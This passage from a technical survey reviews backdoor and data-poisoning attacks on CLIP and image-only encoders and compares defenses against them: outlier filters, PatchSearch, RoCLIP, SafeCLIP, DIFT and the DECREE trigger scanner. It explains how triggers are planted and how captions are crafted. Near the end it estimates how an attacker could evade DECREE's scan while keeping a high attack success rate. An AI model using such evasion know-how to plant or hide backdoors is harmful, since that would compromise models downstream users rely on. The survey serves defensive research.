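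SLOF compares distances, but how crowded a region is depends on its volume. If points lie along a line, a radius three times as long covers three times as much of the line. If they lie on a flat surface, it covers nine times the area. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) therefore raises each ratio to a power:

$$
\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}
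$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of points grows with distance from $o$. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random point lies within distance $r$ of $o$, LID is the limit of $rF'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ goes to zero. When $F(r)$ grows like $r^2$, as it does on a surface, the LID is 2. In the example, an LID of 2 at both neighbors squares the ratios 3 and 2 to 9 and 4, so the DAO score is 6.5. SLOF is the special case in which every LID is 1.

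### Why a low poisoning rate helps the defender

At a low poisoning rate, a poisoned image stands out because its batch rarely contains another. Huang and colleagues use random batches to save computation, but the method may also depend on them. At a rate of 0.01%, their copy of CC3M contains about 230 poisoned images. If they compared each poisoned image with the whole dataset, its 16 nearest neighbors could all be other poisoned images, and it would no longer look isolated.

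The attacker could try to get the same result by planting more samples. Huang and colleagues tested this with the patch trigger at poisoning rates of up to 10%. The second column below is the expected number of poisoned images in a batch of 2,048.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch | k-dist AUC | SLOF AUC | DAO AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
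| 1% | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| 10%, with $k=256$ | 205 | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

When 10% of the samples are poisoned, SLOF and DAO perform close to chance with $k = 16$ neighbors. Raising $k$ to 256 restores their performance because there are only 205 poisoned images, so each sample is also compared with clean ones. The failure at $k = 16$ matters less in practice because few attackers could poison 10% of a web dataset.

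The almost perfect detection in the 5% row is harder to explain. With about 100 poisoned images in the batch, most of a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbors should also be poisoned, so isolation can't be the only reason. Huang and colleagues also observe that the region with the poisoned images is sparser than the regions with clean ones, which would give a poisoned image a large k-dist even when its neighbors are poisoned. That fits the k-dist result better than the SLOF result, since SLOF divides by the neighbors' k-dists.

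LID was unreliable as a score by itself. Its AUC was 99.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.01% but 0.3% at a rate of 1%, where almost every poisoned image scored lower than almost every clean one. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate wouldn't know which end of the ranking to remove.

### Detection results on CC3M

The main experiment covers ten attacks on each of two image encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Five of the attacks use the triggers from the earlier table, and Huang and colleagues added five more. One uses a photo filter called Nashville, which changes the colors of the whole image, and another uses BLTO, a trigger that the attacker finds by optimization. Two plant three triggers at once (patch, Nashville and WaNet), one with a shared target and the other with a separate target for each trigger. The last is targeted poisoning of a single picture. The poisoning rate was 0.01%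 for targeted poisoning and 0.1% for the other four added attacks.

They compared their scores with ABL, CD (using the reversed rule) and the detection step of SafeCLIP, a training method that sorts pairs into safe and risky. The table gives the AUC in percent.

| Attack | ResNet-50: ABL | CD | SafeCLIP | DAO | ViT-B/16: ABL | CD | SafeCLIP | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.9 | 97.2 | 83.4 | 99.9 | 29.2 | 8.4 | 85.9 | 95.3 |
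| Patch, clean-label | 63.5 | 48.7 | 46.9 | 97.1 | 57.8 | 50.3 | 44.2 | 70.8 |
| Nashville | 61.7 | 98.3 | 46.4 | 99.6 | 58.9 | 95.4 | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| WaNet | 56.1 | 99.2 | 85.8 | 99.9 | 34.5 | 45.7 | 84.6 | 95.6 |
| Blended | 60.1 | 99.6 | 57.0 | 99.9 | 65.4 | 96.4 | 47.6 | 84.5 |
| SIG | 56.9 | 99.1 | 82.2 | 99.7 | 57.2 | 80.1 | 61.4 | 96.1 |
| BLTO | 58.9 | 97.6 | 84.3 | 99.9 | 29.2 | 77.9 | 83.4 | 94.3 |
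| Three triggers, one target | 47.3 | 99.3 | 81.0 | 99.7 | 23.9 | 61.9 | 82.1 | 96.6 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 53.2 | 95.3 | 78.1 | 98.8 | 30.3 | 51.7 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Targeted poisoning | 55.4 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 92.0 | 98.2 |

On ResNet-50, DAO scores above 97% against every attack, and SLOF and k-dist are within half a point of it. CD is nearly as good except against the clean-label patch, where it does no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the captions in ordinary attacks all follow a template, which gives the model one strong keyword to learn, while clean-label captions are as varied as any others. CD is also slower, taking 11.2 hours on hardware that computed the outlier scores in about 15 minutes. Neither figure includes training the model that supplies the embeddings.

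On ResNet-50, DAO catches 95% of the poisoned images while discarding less than 0.4% of the clean data for most attacks. The exceptions are three triggers with three targets, at 4.3%, and the clean-label patch, at 11.5%. The results on ViT-B/16 are worse, and the AUC overstates how good they are. To catch 95% of the poisoned images, DAO would have to discard 30% of the clean data for the patch trigger and 72% for the blended trigger. The plain k-dist would discard only 6% and 0.07%, but it does worse than DAO when there are three triggers with three targets, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which score to use.

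Huang and colleagues therefore recommend running the detection with ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. This makes sense, but it works only if ResNet-50 learns whatever trigger the attacker planted. They retrained only ResNet-50, so they didn't check whether a vision transformer trained on the cleaned data is safe.

The clean-label patch is the hardest to detect on both encoders. On ViT-B/16, no method's AUC is much above 70%. The backdoor barely worked on that encoder, so the AUC might be low because the model learned little about the patch. But WaNet worked even less well there and DAO still detected it, so the correct captions are probably part of the reason. Because a patched banana photo still has a banana caption, its embedding may stay close to those of other banana photos.

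More data made this attack harder to detect. On ResNet-50, DAO's AUC for detecting it fell from 97% on CC3M to 90% on CC12M and 89% on RedCaps, another collection of captioned web images. Its AUC for the other attacks stayed above 99% on CC12M and above 93% on RedCaps.

### Removing the suspects and retraining

For every attack except BLTO, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on the rest to see whether this prevented the backdoor. The attack success rate fell to 0% for the patch, the clean-label patch and targeted poisoning, and to between 0.2% and 0.6% for WaNet, SIG, the blended trigger and three triggers with one target. It fell only to 9.6% for Nashville and to 15% for three triggers with three targets.

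The 15% ASR may come from poisoned samples that the filter missed. Removing 10% of the data catches at least 95% of the roughly 2,300 samples the attacker planted, which could leave up to about 115. When Huang and colleagues retrained on the same cleaned data with an extra objective that compares images with similar images, the ASR fell to 0.3% or less for all nine attacks. In the two difficult cases, then, filtering accounted for most of the drop in ASR, and the change in training accounted for the rest.

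Removing a tenth of the data did little harm. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet never dropped by more than one percentage point, and in four of the nine cases it rose slightly. The average accuracy of linear probes on seven datasets also stayed within about a point, except after filtering for three triggers with one target, when it fell from 57.3% to 54.2% and accuracy on a dataset of food photos fell from 54% to 47%. Huang and colleagues describe the linear-probe results as consistent with no loss, which slightly overstates them. A defender can also remove less, since 5% was enough against the triggers they tested and 1% was enough against the patch.

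Huang and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, in which the attacker controls the training and adds the poisoned samples' SLOF scores to the loss so that training makes those samples less isolated. The detection AUC rose to 100%. They argue that an attacker can make a sample blend in with one set of neighbors but not with every random batch the defender might draw.

This was not a hard test, because an attacker who only plants data can't change the loss, and one who can change the loss would publish the finished model, leaving nobody to filter the data. A more useful test would include poisoned samples that the attacker designed to have ordinary embeddings. BadCLIP's trigger comes closer to that, but the ten attacks include neither BadCLIP nor any attack that hides its trigger in the text. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) studies poisoning through captions in CLIP pre-training and claims that such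 attacks are harder to detect, while Huang and colleagues score only the images.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison and inspected the highest-scoring images. Many were placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available", which websites serve in place of deleted photos. The captions still describe the old photos, so these pairs are useless for training. This helps explain why removing 10% of the dataset reduced accuracy so little.

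The training data also contained 798 similar images with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They make up about 0.03% of the data, three times the poisoning rate at which a planted patch reached a 100% attack success rate. Nobody seems to have put them there on purpose, but near-identical images with one caption closely resemble a poisoned set, and the model might have learned them as a natural backdoor.

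To test this, they used their version of Neural Cleanse, which also penalizes rough, noisy patterns, to search for a pattern that would pull any image's embedding toward the cake caption. With the pattern they found, their own CC3M model matched 92.4% of ImageNet test images to that caption. They repeated the search on a ResNet-50 model trained on CC12M by OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open versions of CLIP, and that model matched 98.9% of the images to the caption.

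Search methods like this can find a pattern that fools a network even where there is no backdoor. As a check, Huang and colleagues ran the same search twice for "a photo of great white shark", and the resulting patterns worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images. These rates are far below the cake pattern's, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures and the shark searches started from random noise. Part of the cake pattern's effect could also come from the model correctly recognizing the birthday cake pasted onto each image. A shark search that started from a photo of a shark would have been a better control.

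Even so, the detector found a real anomaly in a public model's training data, one that the group that trained the model had no reason to look for. At this stage, a dataset owner has reason to remove the 798 copies of one cake whether the backdoor was planted or accidental.

### Searching for patches in images without captions

Encoders like SimCLR train on images alone, so there are no captions for an attacker to falsify or for a filter to compare with the images. An attacker can still plant a backdoor by pasting a patch onto photos from one category, such as tabby cats. The encoder learns to associate the patch with the cats, and a classifier built on it later labels any patched image "tabby cat". *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi et al., 2023) describes PatchSearch, a filter for this attack. Like the outlier detectors, PatchSearch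 begins by training an encoder on the suspect data.

PatchSearch first sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters with k-means and uses the clusters in place of class labels. To score an image, it uses Grad-CAM, a standard tool for interpreting classifiers, to produce a heat map of the regions that most influence which cluster the image is assigned to. It cuts out the 60-by-60-pixel square with the highest values and pastes it onto 1,000 other images, chosen from near the centers of their clusters so that they are hard to move to another cluster. The image's poison score is the number of these test images that switch to its cluster. A square containing a trigger will switch many more of them than a square from an ordinary photo.

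Scoring every image this way would be slow, so the search eliminates clusters in rounds. Each round scores two random images per remaining cluster, gives each cluster the higher score, and drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores. The first round scores 2,000 images, the second 1,500, and so on, for a total of about 8,000, or 6% of the dataset.

Tejankar and colleagues paste the 20 highest-scoring squares at random positions onto images from the dataset and train a separate small classifier to tell the altered images from the unaltered ones. Some of the unaltered images already contain the attacker's trigger, so the researchers leave out the most suspicious tenth and stop training early. They then run the classifier on the whole dataset, remove every image it flags, and train a new encoder on the rest.

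PatchSearch was tested on 127,000 ImageNet photos from 100 categories. In the main setting, the attacker had patched about 650 photos, or half of one category. The filter found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images in each of three settings, and 48% to 60% of the images it removed were poisoned. With a small ResNet-18 encoder, it removed 1,115 images on average, of which roughly 480 were clean, a trivial loss from a dataset of this size. In one example, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 38.2% to 63.7% after filtering, compared with 64.6% for an encoder trained on clean data.

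PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a small patch with a strong effect. Tejankar and colleagues tested it only on patches, which were 50 pixels wide and covered about 5% of the image, so they fitted inside the square that PatchSearch cuts out. Triggers such as a blended picture, a color filter or a WaNet distortion cover the whole image. A 60-pixel piece of such a trigger would probably not move many test images to another cluster, so the search would give the poisoned image a low score.

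PatchSearch also depends on the poisoned images forming clusters of their own. This is compatible with the finding that poisoned samples in CLIP data are isolated, because triggered images are close to one another and far from everything else. Across a whole dataset, 650 of them form a group, while a small random batch may contain only one. PatchSearch should therefore have more trouble when poisoned images are rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, its test dataset would contain 13 of them, and they might share a cluster with ordinary photos. If one in ten images in a cluster is poisoned, two random draws miss the poison 81% of the time, and the search may drop the cluster after the first round.

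PatchSearch also failed when Tejankar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, because the attack was too weak to detect. They instead cleaned that encoder's training data using a vision transformer trained with a newer method, because the transformer learned the backdoor more readily. Huang and colleagues recommend ResNet-50 for a similar reason. In both cases, the best model for finding the poison is one that is easy to backdoor, so the defender trains it only for filtering and then discards it.

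## Training so that poisoned samples are not learned

The outlier filters described above need two training runs, one to find the poisoned samples and one on the remaining data. Robust training is meant to produce a clean model from a single run on the whole suspect dataset. The defender has to keep the model from associating the poisoned images with their false captions, but doesn't have to identify every poisoned sample.

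### Swapping the captions

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which relies on the model learning poisoned pairs more slowly than clean ones early in training. Thousands of truck photos with truck captions push the encoders in the same direction, so the similarity between these photos and their captions rises quickly. Few other pairs resemble a patched truck photo with a banana caption, so the similarity between that photo and its caption rises more slowly. For a while, the photo is still closer to truck captions than to banana captions.

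RoCLIP keeps a pool $P$ of caption embeddings, about 2% the size of the dataset, and replaces the oldest ones after every batch. In every third epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data), it ignores each image's own caption and uses the closest one in the pool:

$$
\tilde z^t_j=\arg\min_{z\in P}\lVert z^x_j-z\rVert_2
$$

The loss is the usual CLIP loss with $\tilde z^t_j$ in place of the caption embedding $z^t_j$.

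The patched truck photo has the caption "a photo of a banana". Suppose the pool contains "an old pickup in a field", "a bowl of fruit" and "a child on a swing", with similarities to the photo of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08. An ordinary epoch would move the photo's embedding toward the banana caption, but a RoCLIP epoch moves it toward the pickup caption because that is the most similar one in the pool. Other patched photos, of dogs or beaches, move toward captions about dogs or beaches, so the patch no longer predicts any particular caption. A clean truck photo loses little from the swap, since the pickup caption describes it almost as well as its own.

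Because the swapped captions are often wrong, especially early in training, RoCLIP trains on the original pairs, including the poisoned ones, for two epochs between swaps. During those epochs it relies on data augmentation for protection. It randomly crops, flips, blurs and recolors the images, and it deletes or rearranges words in the captions or replaces them with synonyms. A random crop can remove a trigger patch from the image.

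The main test used one million pairs from CC3M and a ResNet-50 image encoder. Without a defense, targeted poisoning worked on 15 of 16 chosen pictures, and a patch backdoor had an ASR of 78%. With RoCLIP, targeted poisoning worked on two of the 16 pictures, and the backdoor's ASR fell to 0%. The reported poisoning rate of 0.005% counts only the 50 false captions given to each targeted picture; the false captions for all 16 pictures made up 0.08% of the data. Swapping captions every second epoch stopped targeted poisoning completely at per-picture rates up to 0.5% and limited its success rate to 12.5% at a per-picture rate of 1%.

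The paper claims that RoCLIP doesn't harm performance and improves linear probes by up to 10 percentage points. But zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of almost a third. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 34.9% to 30.1%, and to 21.3% with the more frequent swaps. The gain in linear probes came from the augmentation, which the plain CLIP model didn't have. A smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs separates the two parts of the method:

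| Training method | Targeted poisoning ASR | Patch ASR | Linear-probe accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.3% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.7% | 60.1% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Augmentation alone nearly eliminated the patch backdoor and gave the best accuracy. The pool mainly helped by stopping the remaining targeted poisoning, but it lowered accuracy by almost six points. RoCLIP increases computation by about 6% per epoch, mostly because of augmentation.

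Caption swapping will strengthen the backdoor once the model has linked the patch to bananas, because the closest caption to a patched photo will then be about bananas. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman stopped training after 24 epochs, partly because longer training made the model easier to poison. An attacker might also pick a target that resembles the real content, such as "cat" for a photo of a dog, so that the photo's nearest captions could already be about the target. Yang and colleagues tested eight pairs of similar categories and report that RoCLIP still worked.

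### Training on safe and risky pairs differently

A simpler defense trains CLIP normally for one epoch, then discards the image-caption pairs whose similarity is still low. When the RoCLIP paper tested this, removing 75% of the poisoned pairs also removed 16% of the clean pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.005%, 44% at 0.01% and 98% at 0.1%. At the higher rates, most poisoned pairs already had similarities as high as those of clean pairs after one epoch.

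The same three researchers built their second defense, SafeCLIP, around this problem. The RoCLIP paper says a model has to train on poisoned pairs consistently before it learns them, but Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), warn that training on them once can be enough. SafeCLIP therefore tries to set the poisoned pairs aside before normal CLIP training begins:

1. For five epochs, train the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone.
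2. Go through all the pairs once with the CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.
3. Measure the similarity between each image and its caption, and use it to split the pairs into a safe set and a risky set.
4. Continue with the CLIP loss on the safe pairs and separate image and text losses on the risky ones. After each epoch, measure the similarities again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

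After the first step, which does not compare photos with captions, the patched truck photo should be close to other truck photos and its caption close to other captions about bananas. The slow pass in the second step brings large groups together, such as truck photos and truck captions, but has little effect on a few mismatched pairs, so the truck photo should still have a low similarity to its banana caption.

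For image $i$ in a batch of $N$, the loss in the first step is

$$
L_{\text{uni}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i),z_i^+\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i),z_k^+\rangle/\tau)}
$$

where $z_i^+$ is the embedding of an altered copy of the image, $\mathrm{NN}(z_i)$ is the closest embedding to $z_i$ in a pool of other images, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The text encoder uses the same loss on captions. SimCLR would compare two copies of the same image. SafeCLIP substitutes a neighbor for one of them so that images with the same patch are less likely to form a tight group.

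To split the pairs, SafeCLIP fits two bell curves to the similarities (a Gaussian mixture model). A pair is safe if its probability of belonging to the curve with the higher average is above 0.9. On a million pairs from CC3M, 11% were safe at first, and the poisoning rate fell from 0.05% in the whole dataset to 0.0004% in the safe set. The loss from then on is

$$
L_{\text{SafeCLIP}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{safe}})+L_{\text{uni}}(D_{\text{risky}})
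$$

with augmentation of the safe pairs. The model still learns from risky images and risky captions, but not that they belong together.

The defense assumes that poisoned pairs look mismatched after the warm-up, and the warm-up has little room for error. With one slow pass over all the pairs, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set. With no slow pass, 12% did, because the image and text embeddings were still nearly unrelated. With two passes, 7% did, because the model had started to learn the false captions. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 increased the initial safe set to 45% of the data but left 17 times as much poison in it. A poisoned pair that gets into the safe set receives the CLIP loss, which raises its similarity and could keep it there. The researchers argue that later updates remove such pairs if there are only a few.

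In the SafeCLIP paper's own tests on CC3M, the poisoning rate was 0.05% for targeted poisoning and the patch trigger, and 0.15% for the blended trigger, WaNet and a label-consistent attack. Attack success rates were between 58% and 100% on undefended models and at most 0.3% with SafeCLIP. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.4% to 18.2%, but the average over ten datasets rose by 0.9 points. RoCLIP lowered that average by 9.7 points, though it ran for half as many epochs. SafeCLIP's five warm-up epochs and repeated splits increased total training time by about 30%.

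The results at higher poisoning rates are less clear. At 0.1%, targeted poisoning worked on one of 16 pictures. At 0.5%, the paper reports a 0% ASR for the patch on MSCOCO, a dataset of 80,000 captioned images, but also says the warm-up couldn't separate most poisoned pairs from clean ones. It says a small set of trusted pairs could help.

### What independent tests found

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on their 2.3 million CC3M pairs with ResNet-50 and got much worse results. The table gives the ASR.

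| Attack | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Nashville | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% |
| WaNet | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| Blended | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% |
| SIG | 67.3% | 48.2% | 68.7% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

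Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 16% to 17% for the undefended models, 12% to 15% with RoCLIP, and 16% to 18% with SafeCLIP. The retest's results therefore match the SafeCLIP paper's on accuracy but not on protection. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single picture, while the original tests used 16. The blended trigger result is harder to explain, because both methods had brought that trigger's ASR on CC3M to 0.3% or less in the original tests, which used a higher poisoning rate. The two groups used different targets and trained on different copies of the dataset, but it isn't clear that either difference matters.

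How much of the image a trigger covers may explain part of the pattern. Cropping often removes a patch, but it can't remove a trigger that covers the whole picture, like the blended image, SIG or the Nashville filter. Such a trigger could also pull poisoned images together during SafeCLIP's warm-up. Its similarity scores separated poisoned from clean pairs at close to chance level for the Nashville and blended triggers, which fits the high ASRs. For SIG they did much better than chance, yet SafeCLIP gave no protection. One possible reason is that the safe set keeps growing. If it starts at 18% of CC3M and gains 1% of the data per epoch, it will contain more than half of all pairs by the end of a 48-epoch run, so poisoned pairs with average similarity will eventually enter it.

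Clean-label attacks violate SafeCLIP's assumption that poisoned images and captions are mismatched, because a patched banana photo with a banana caption is a correct pair. For a version of this attack, the SafeCLIP paper reports that 94.5% of the patched images still ended up in the risky set and that the ASR was 0% for linear probes. Huang and colleagues measured zero-shot classification instead and got an ASR of 19.9%. RoCLIP did better here. Its caption pool probably wasn't the reason, since the closest caption to a banana photo is still about a banana. Augmentation is a more likely explanation.

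For eight of the nine attacks, filtering with DAO and retraining gave an ASR no higher than either method's. The exception was the attack with three triggers and three targets, where RoCLIP's ASR was about one point lower. Huang and colleagues were comparing other people's defenses with their own. They also suggest running robust training on the filtered data.

Attackers can also choose better captions. For targeted poisoning, *ToxicTextCLIP* starts with real captions that mention the target class. It removes a few words at a time to separate the object from its background, and prefers captions whose background suits the class. A text generator then writes more captions like them. With 35 such captions for each of 24 pictures, in a dataset of one million CC3M pairs, the attack worked on 96% of the pictures without a defense, 71% with RoCLIP and about 64% with SafeCLIP. The older method of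 Yang, He and colleagues worked on 62.5%, 33% and 25%, respectively.

*ToxicTextCLIP* also plants triggers in search queries. After a model trained on 50 boat images with poisoned captions, adding the sentence "Please return high-quality results." to a query put a boat image first in 99% of test searches. The rate was still 91% with RoCLIP and 61% with SafeCLIP. The defended models trained for only ten epochs, compared with 24 and 48 in the original papers. Shorter training gives SafeCLIP less time to sort the pairs but also gives the model less time to learn the poison, so it could have raised or lowered these rates.

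### Unlearning a backdoor during training

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP need captions, so they can't protect an encoder that learns from images alone. In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose defending such encoders by letting a backdoor form, using it to find the poisoned images, and removing it before training ends.

After each epoch, DIFT computes every image's k-dist. Unlike the outlier filters, it flags the images with the smallest distances. Some ordinary images also have very close neighbors, so DIFT compares each flagged image with ten trusted images from every class. An ordinary image should be near the trusted images of at least one class, while a poisoned one should be far from them all. DIFT repeats this check after later epochs, keeping only the images it flags every time, until the list stops changing. It then adds images close to those on the list using label spreading, an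 algorithm that passes labels between nearby points.

Next it fine-tunes the encoder on the $n$ suspected images alone, minimizing

$$
L_{\text{ft}}=-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i\rVert^2
$$

The first term pushes the embeddings of the suspected images apart, which undoes the similarity caused by the trigger. The second keeps the embeddings from growing without limit, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. DIFT then removes the suspected images, restarts the learning-rate schedule and trains for the remaining epochs.

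The main tests used a poisoning rate of 1% and an attack called CTRL, which strengthens certain frequencies in images from the target class. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also ran a defense from *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which filters out dense clusters and retrains the encoder. These are the results with SimCLR:

| Dataset | ASR: no defense | Filter and retrain | DIFT | Accuracy: no defense | DIFT |
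|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 2.0% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 0.7% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 50.2% | 45.9% |

The results were similar with MoCo and BYOL, two other methods for training encoders on images alone. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes that Zhu and colleagues shrank to 64 by 64 pixels, DIFT lowered accuracy by three to four points with all three methods. The unlearning step is essential because removing the poison partway through training does little to undo what the encoder has already learned. Without unlearning, the ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR was 86.4%.

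### Why poisoned samples can look crowded or isolated

DIFT flags images in unusually crowded neighborhoods as likely poisoned, while the filter of Huang and colleagues flags those in unusually sparse ones. Both methods can work because they compare each image with different sets of neighbors. At a poisoning rate of 1%, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images include 500 poisoned ones. DIFT searches the whole training set, so each poisoned image has 499 others that share its trigger, and its nearest neighbors are very close. Huang and colleagues use small random batches, which rarely contain a second poisoned image when the poisoning rate is low, so a poisoned image usually has no close neighbors in its batch.

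Huang and colleagues checked this by raising the share of poisoned images in a batch from 0.1% to 12.5%. The k-dist of clean images hardly changed, but that of poisoned images fell sharply. Zhu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the distance between poisoned embeddings that gets looser as the poisoning rate falls. The same poisoned images could therefore look isolated in a small batch and crowded in the full dataset.

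The number of poisoned neighbors doesn't explain everything, since k-dist still worked on CC3M batches with about 100 poisoned images. The type of training may matter too. Triggered images had nearly identical embeddings in the CIFAR-10 encoder that Feng and colleagues measured, but less similar ones in Carlini and Terzis's CLIP models, so they may cluster less tightly in CLIP.

Applying DIFT to CLIP's training data would therefore take more than reversing a score, because web data contains many harmless crowded groups, such as the 798 birthday cakes in CC3M. DIFT would need its trusted images to distinguish these groups from poisoned ones, but web data has no fixed list of classes from which to choose trusted images. If they covered only ImageNet's classes, a harmless group of near-identical photos of anything else could be far from every trusted image and be mistaken for poison.

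## Scanning a finished model for a hidden trigger

A defender can scan an encoder for a hidden trigger using only its weights and some ordinary images or sentences. Neural Cleanse goes through a list of labels, which an encoder doesn't have, so a scanner for encoders must look for another sign of a trigger.

### Searching for a patch that makes all images alike

DECREE relies on the fact that a backdoor moves every triggered image toward the same target, so triggered images end up close to one another whatever the target is. Feng and colleagues measured this on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. Triggered images had an average similarity of 0.99 in their backdoored encoder but 0.29 in a clean one, barely above the 0.22 for the same images without the trigger.

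A defender doesn't know the trigger but can search for any pattern that has this effect. As before, $x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$ is an image altered with the mask $m$ and the pattern $\Delta$. For a batch of $N$ images and an encoder $f$, DECREE solves

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)>0.99 .
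$$

In words, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the embeddings of all the altered images nearly identical. (The paper's formula for adding the pattern reverses the meaning of $m$, which doesn't fit its own size penalty.)

A solution always exists, because a mask of 1 everywhere turns all the images into the same picture. The scan therefore depends on how small the mask can get. In a clean encoder, a photo of a dog and a photo of a truck keep different embeddings until the pattern hides most of what distinguishes them. A small patch can be enough to make the embeddings match in a backdoored encoder, because the encoder gives the patch more weight than the rest of the picture.

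DECREE then divides the sum of the mask's values by the number of pixels and reports a backdoor if this relative size is below 0.1. For example, an opaque patch of 24 by 24 pixels covers 576 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, so its relative size is 0.011. Feng and colleagues used triggers of this size in their larger encoders. In the encoders for CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images, they used a 10-by-10 square, whose relative size of 0.098 is just under the threshold.

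DECREE's search usually finds a pattern smaller than the planted trigger, which gives the method some room for error. Feng and colleagues explain that the encoder learns only part of the trigger. The recovered pattern had a relative size of 0.037 for a white 10-by-10 square and 0.049 for a 14-by-14 square, which covers 19% of the image. Green and purple squares came closer to the threshold, at about 0.08.

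The search can use images from outside the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues scanned CIFAR-10 encoders with images from STL-10 and still separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. Fifty images gave almost the same result as a thousand. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, because DECREE searches for one pattern instead of one per label.

### DECREE's results and blind spots

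The main test covered 444 encoders, 333 of which had a backdoor. The backdoor's target was an image in some of the CLIP encoders and a set of captions, such as "a photo of a truck", in others.

| Encoders | Backdoored | Found | Clean | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image target | 225 | 225 | 75 | 2 |
| ImageNet, image target | 36 | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| CLIP, image target | 36 | 36 | 12 | 0 |
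| CLIP, caption target | 36 | 33 | 12 | 0 |

Accuracy was 97.7% for targets from SVHN and 99.1% for those from GTSRB and from STL-10. The three backdoored encoders that DECREE missed were all CLIP encoders with captions about the digit "one" as the target. Feng and colleagues suggest that several captions make a less concentrated target than a single image. This fits Carlini and Terzis's results for their poisoned CLIP models, where triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, well below the 0.99 that DECREE requires.

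These results apply to strong backdoors with patch triggers. For image targets, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders with an ASR of at least 99%. They also seem to have made their CLIP encoders by fine-tuning one OpenAI model on ImageNet, so tests on the clean ones give little evidence of how often DECREE would flag CLIP models that other groups trained from scratch.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. Feng and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss that penalizes similarity between these embeddings, and varied the term's weight. Each row below averages ten CIFAR-10 encoders, with accuracy and ASR measured on STL-10.

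| Weight of the added term | Accuracy | ASR | Relative size of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 |

With a weight of 1, the attack evades detection, but its ASR falls to 69.9% (from 99.9%, according to the paper's text). Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade the scan and keep a high ASR. The two goals conflict, since images that all resemble the target must resemble one another. But a trigger that works 70% of the time is still dangerous, especially if the attacker can try more than once. An attacker could probably also evade the scan with a higher ASR. If both numbers change steadily between the second and third rows, the recovered trigger reaches the threshold of 0.1 at an ASR of about 87%.

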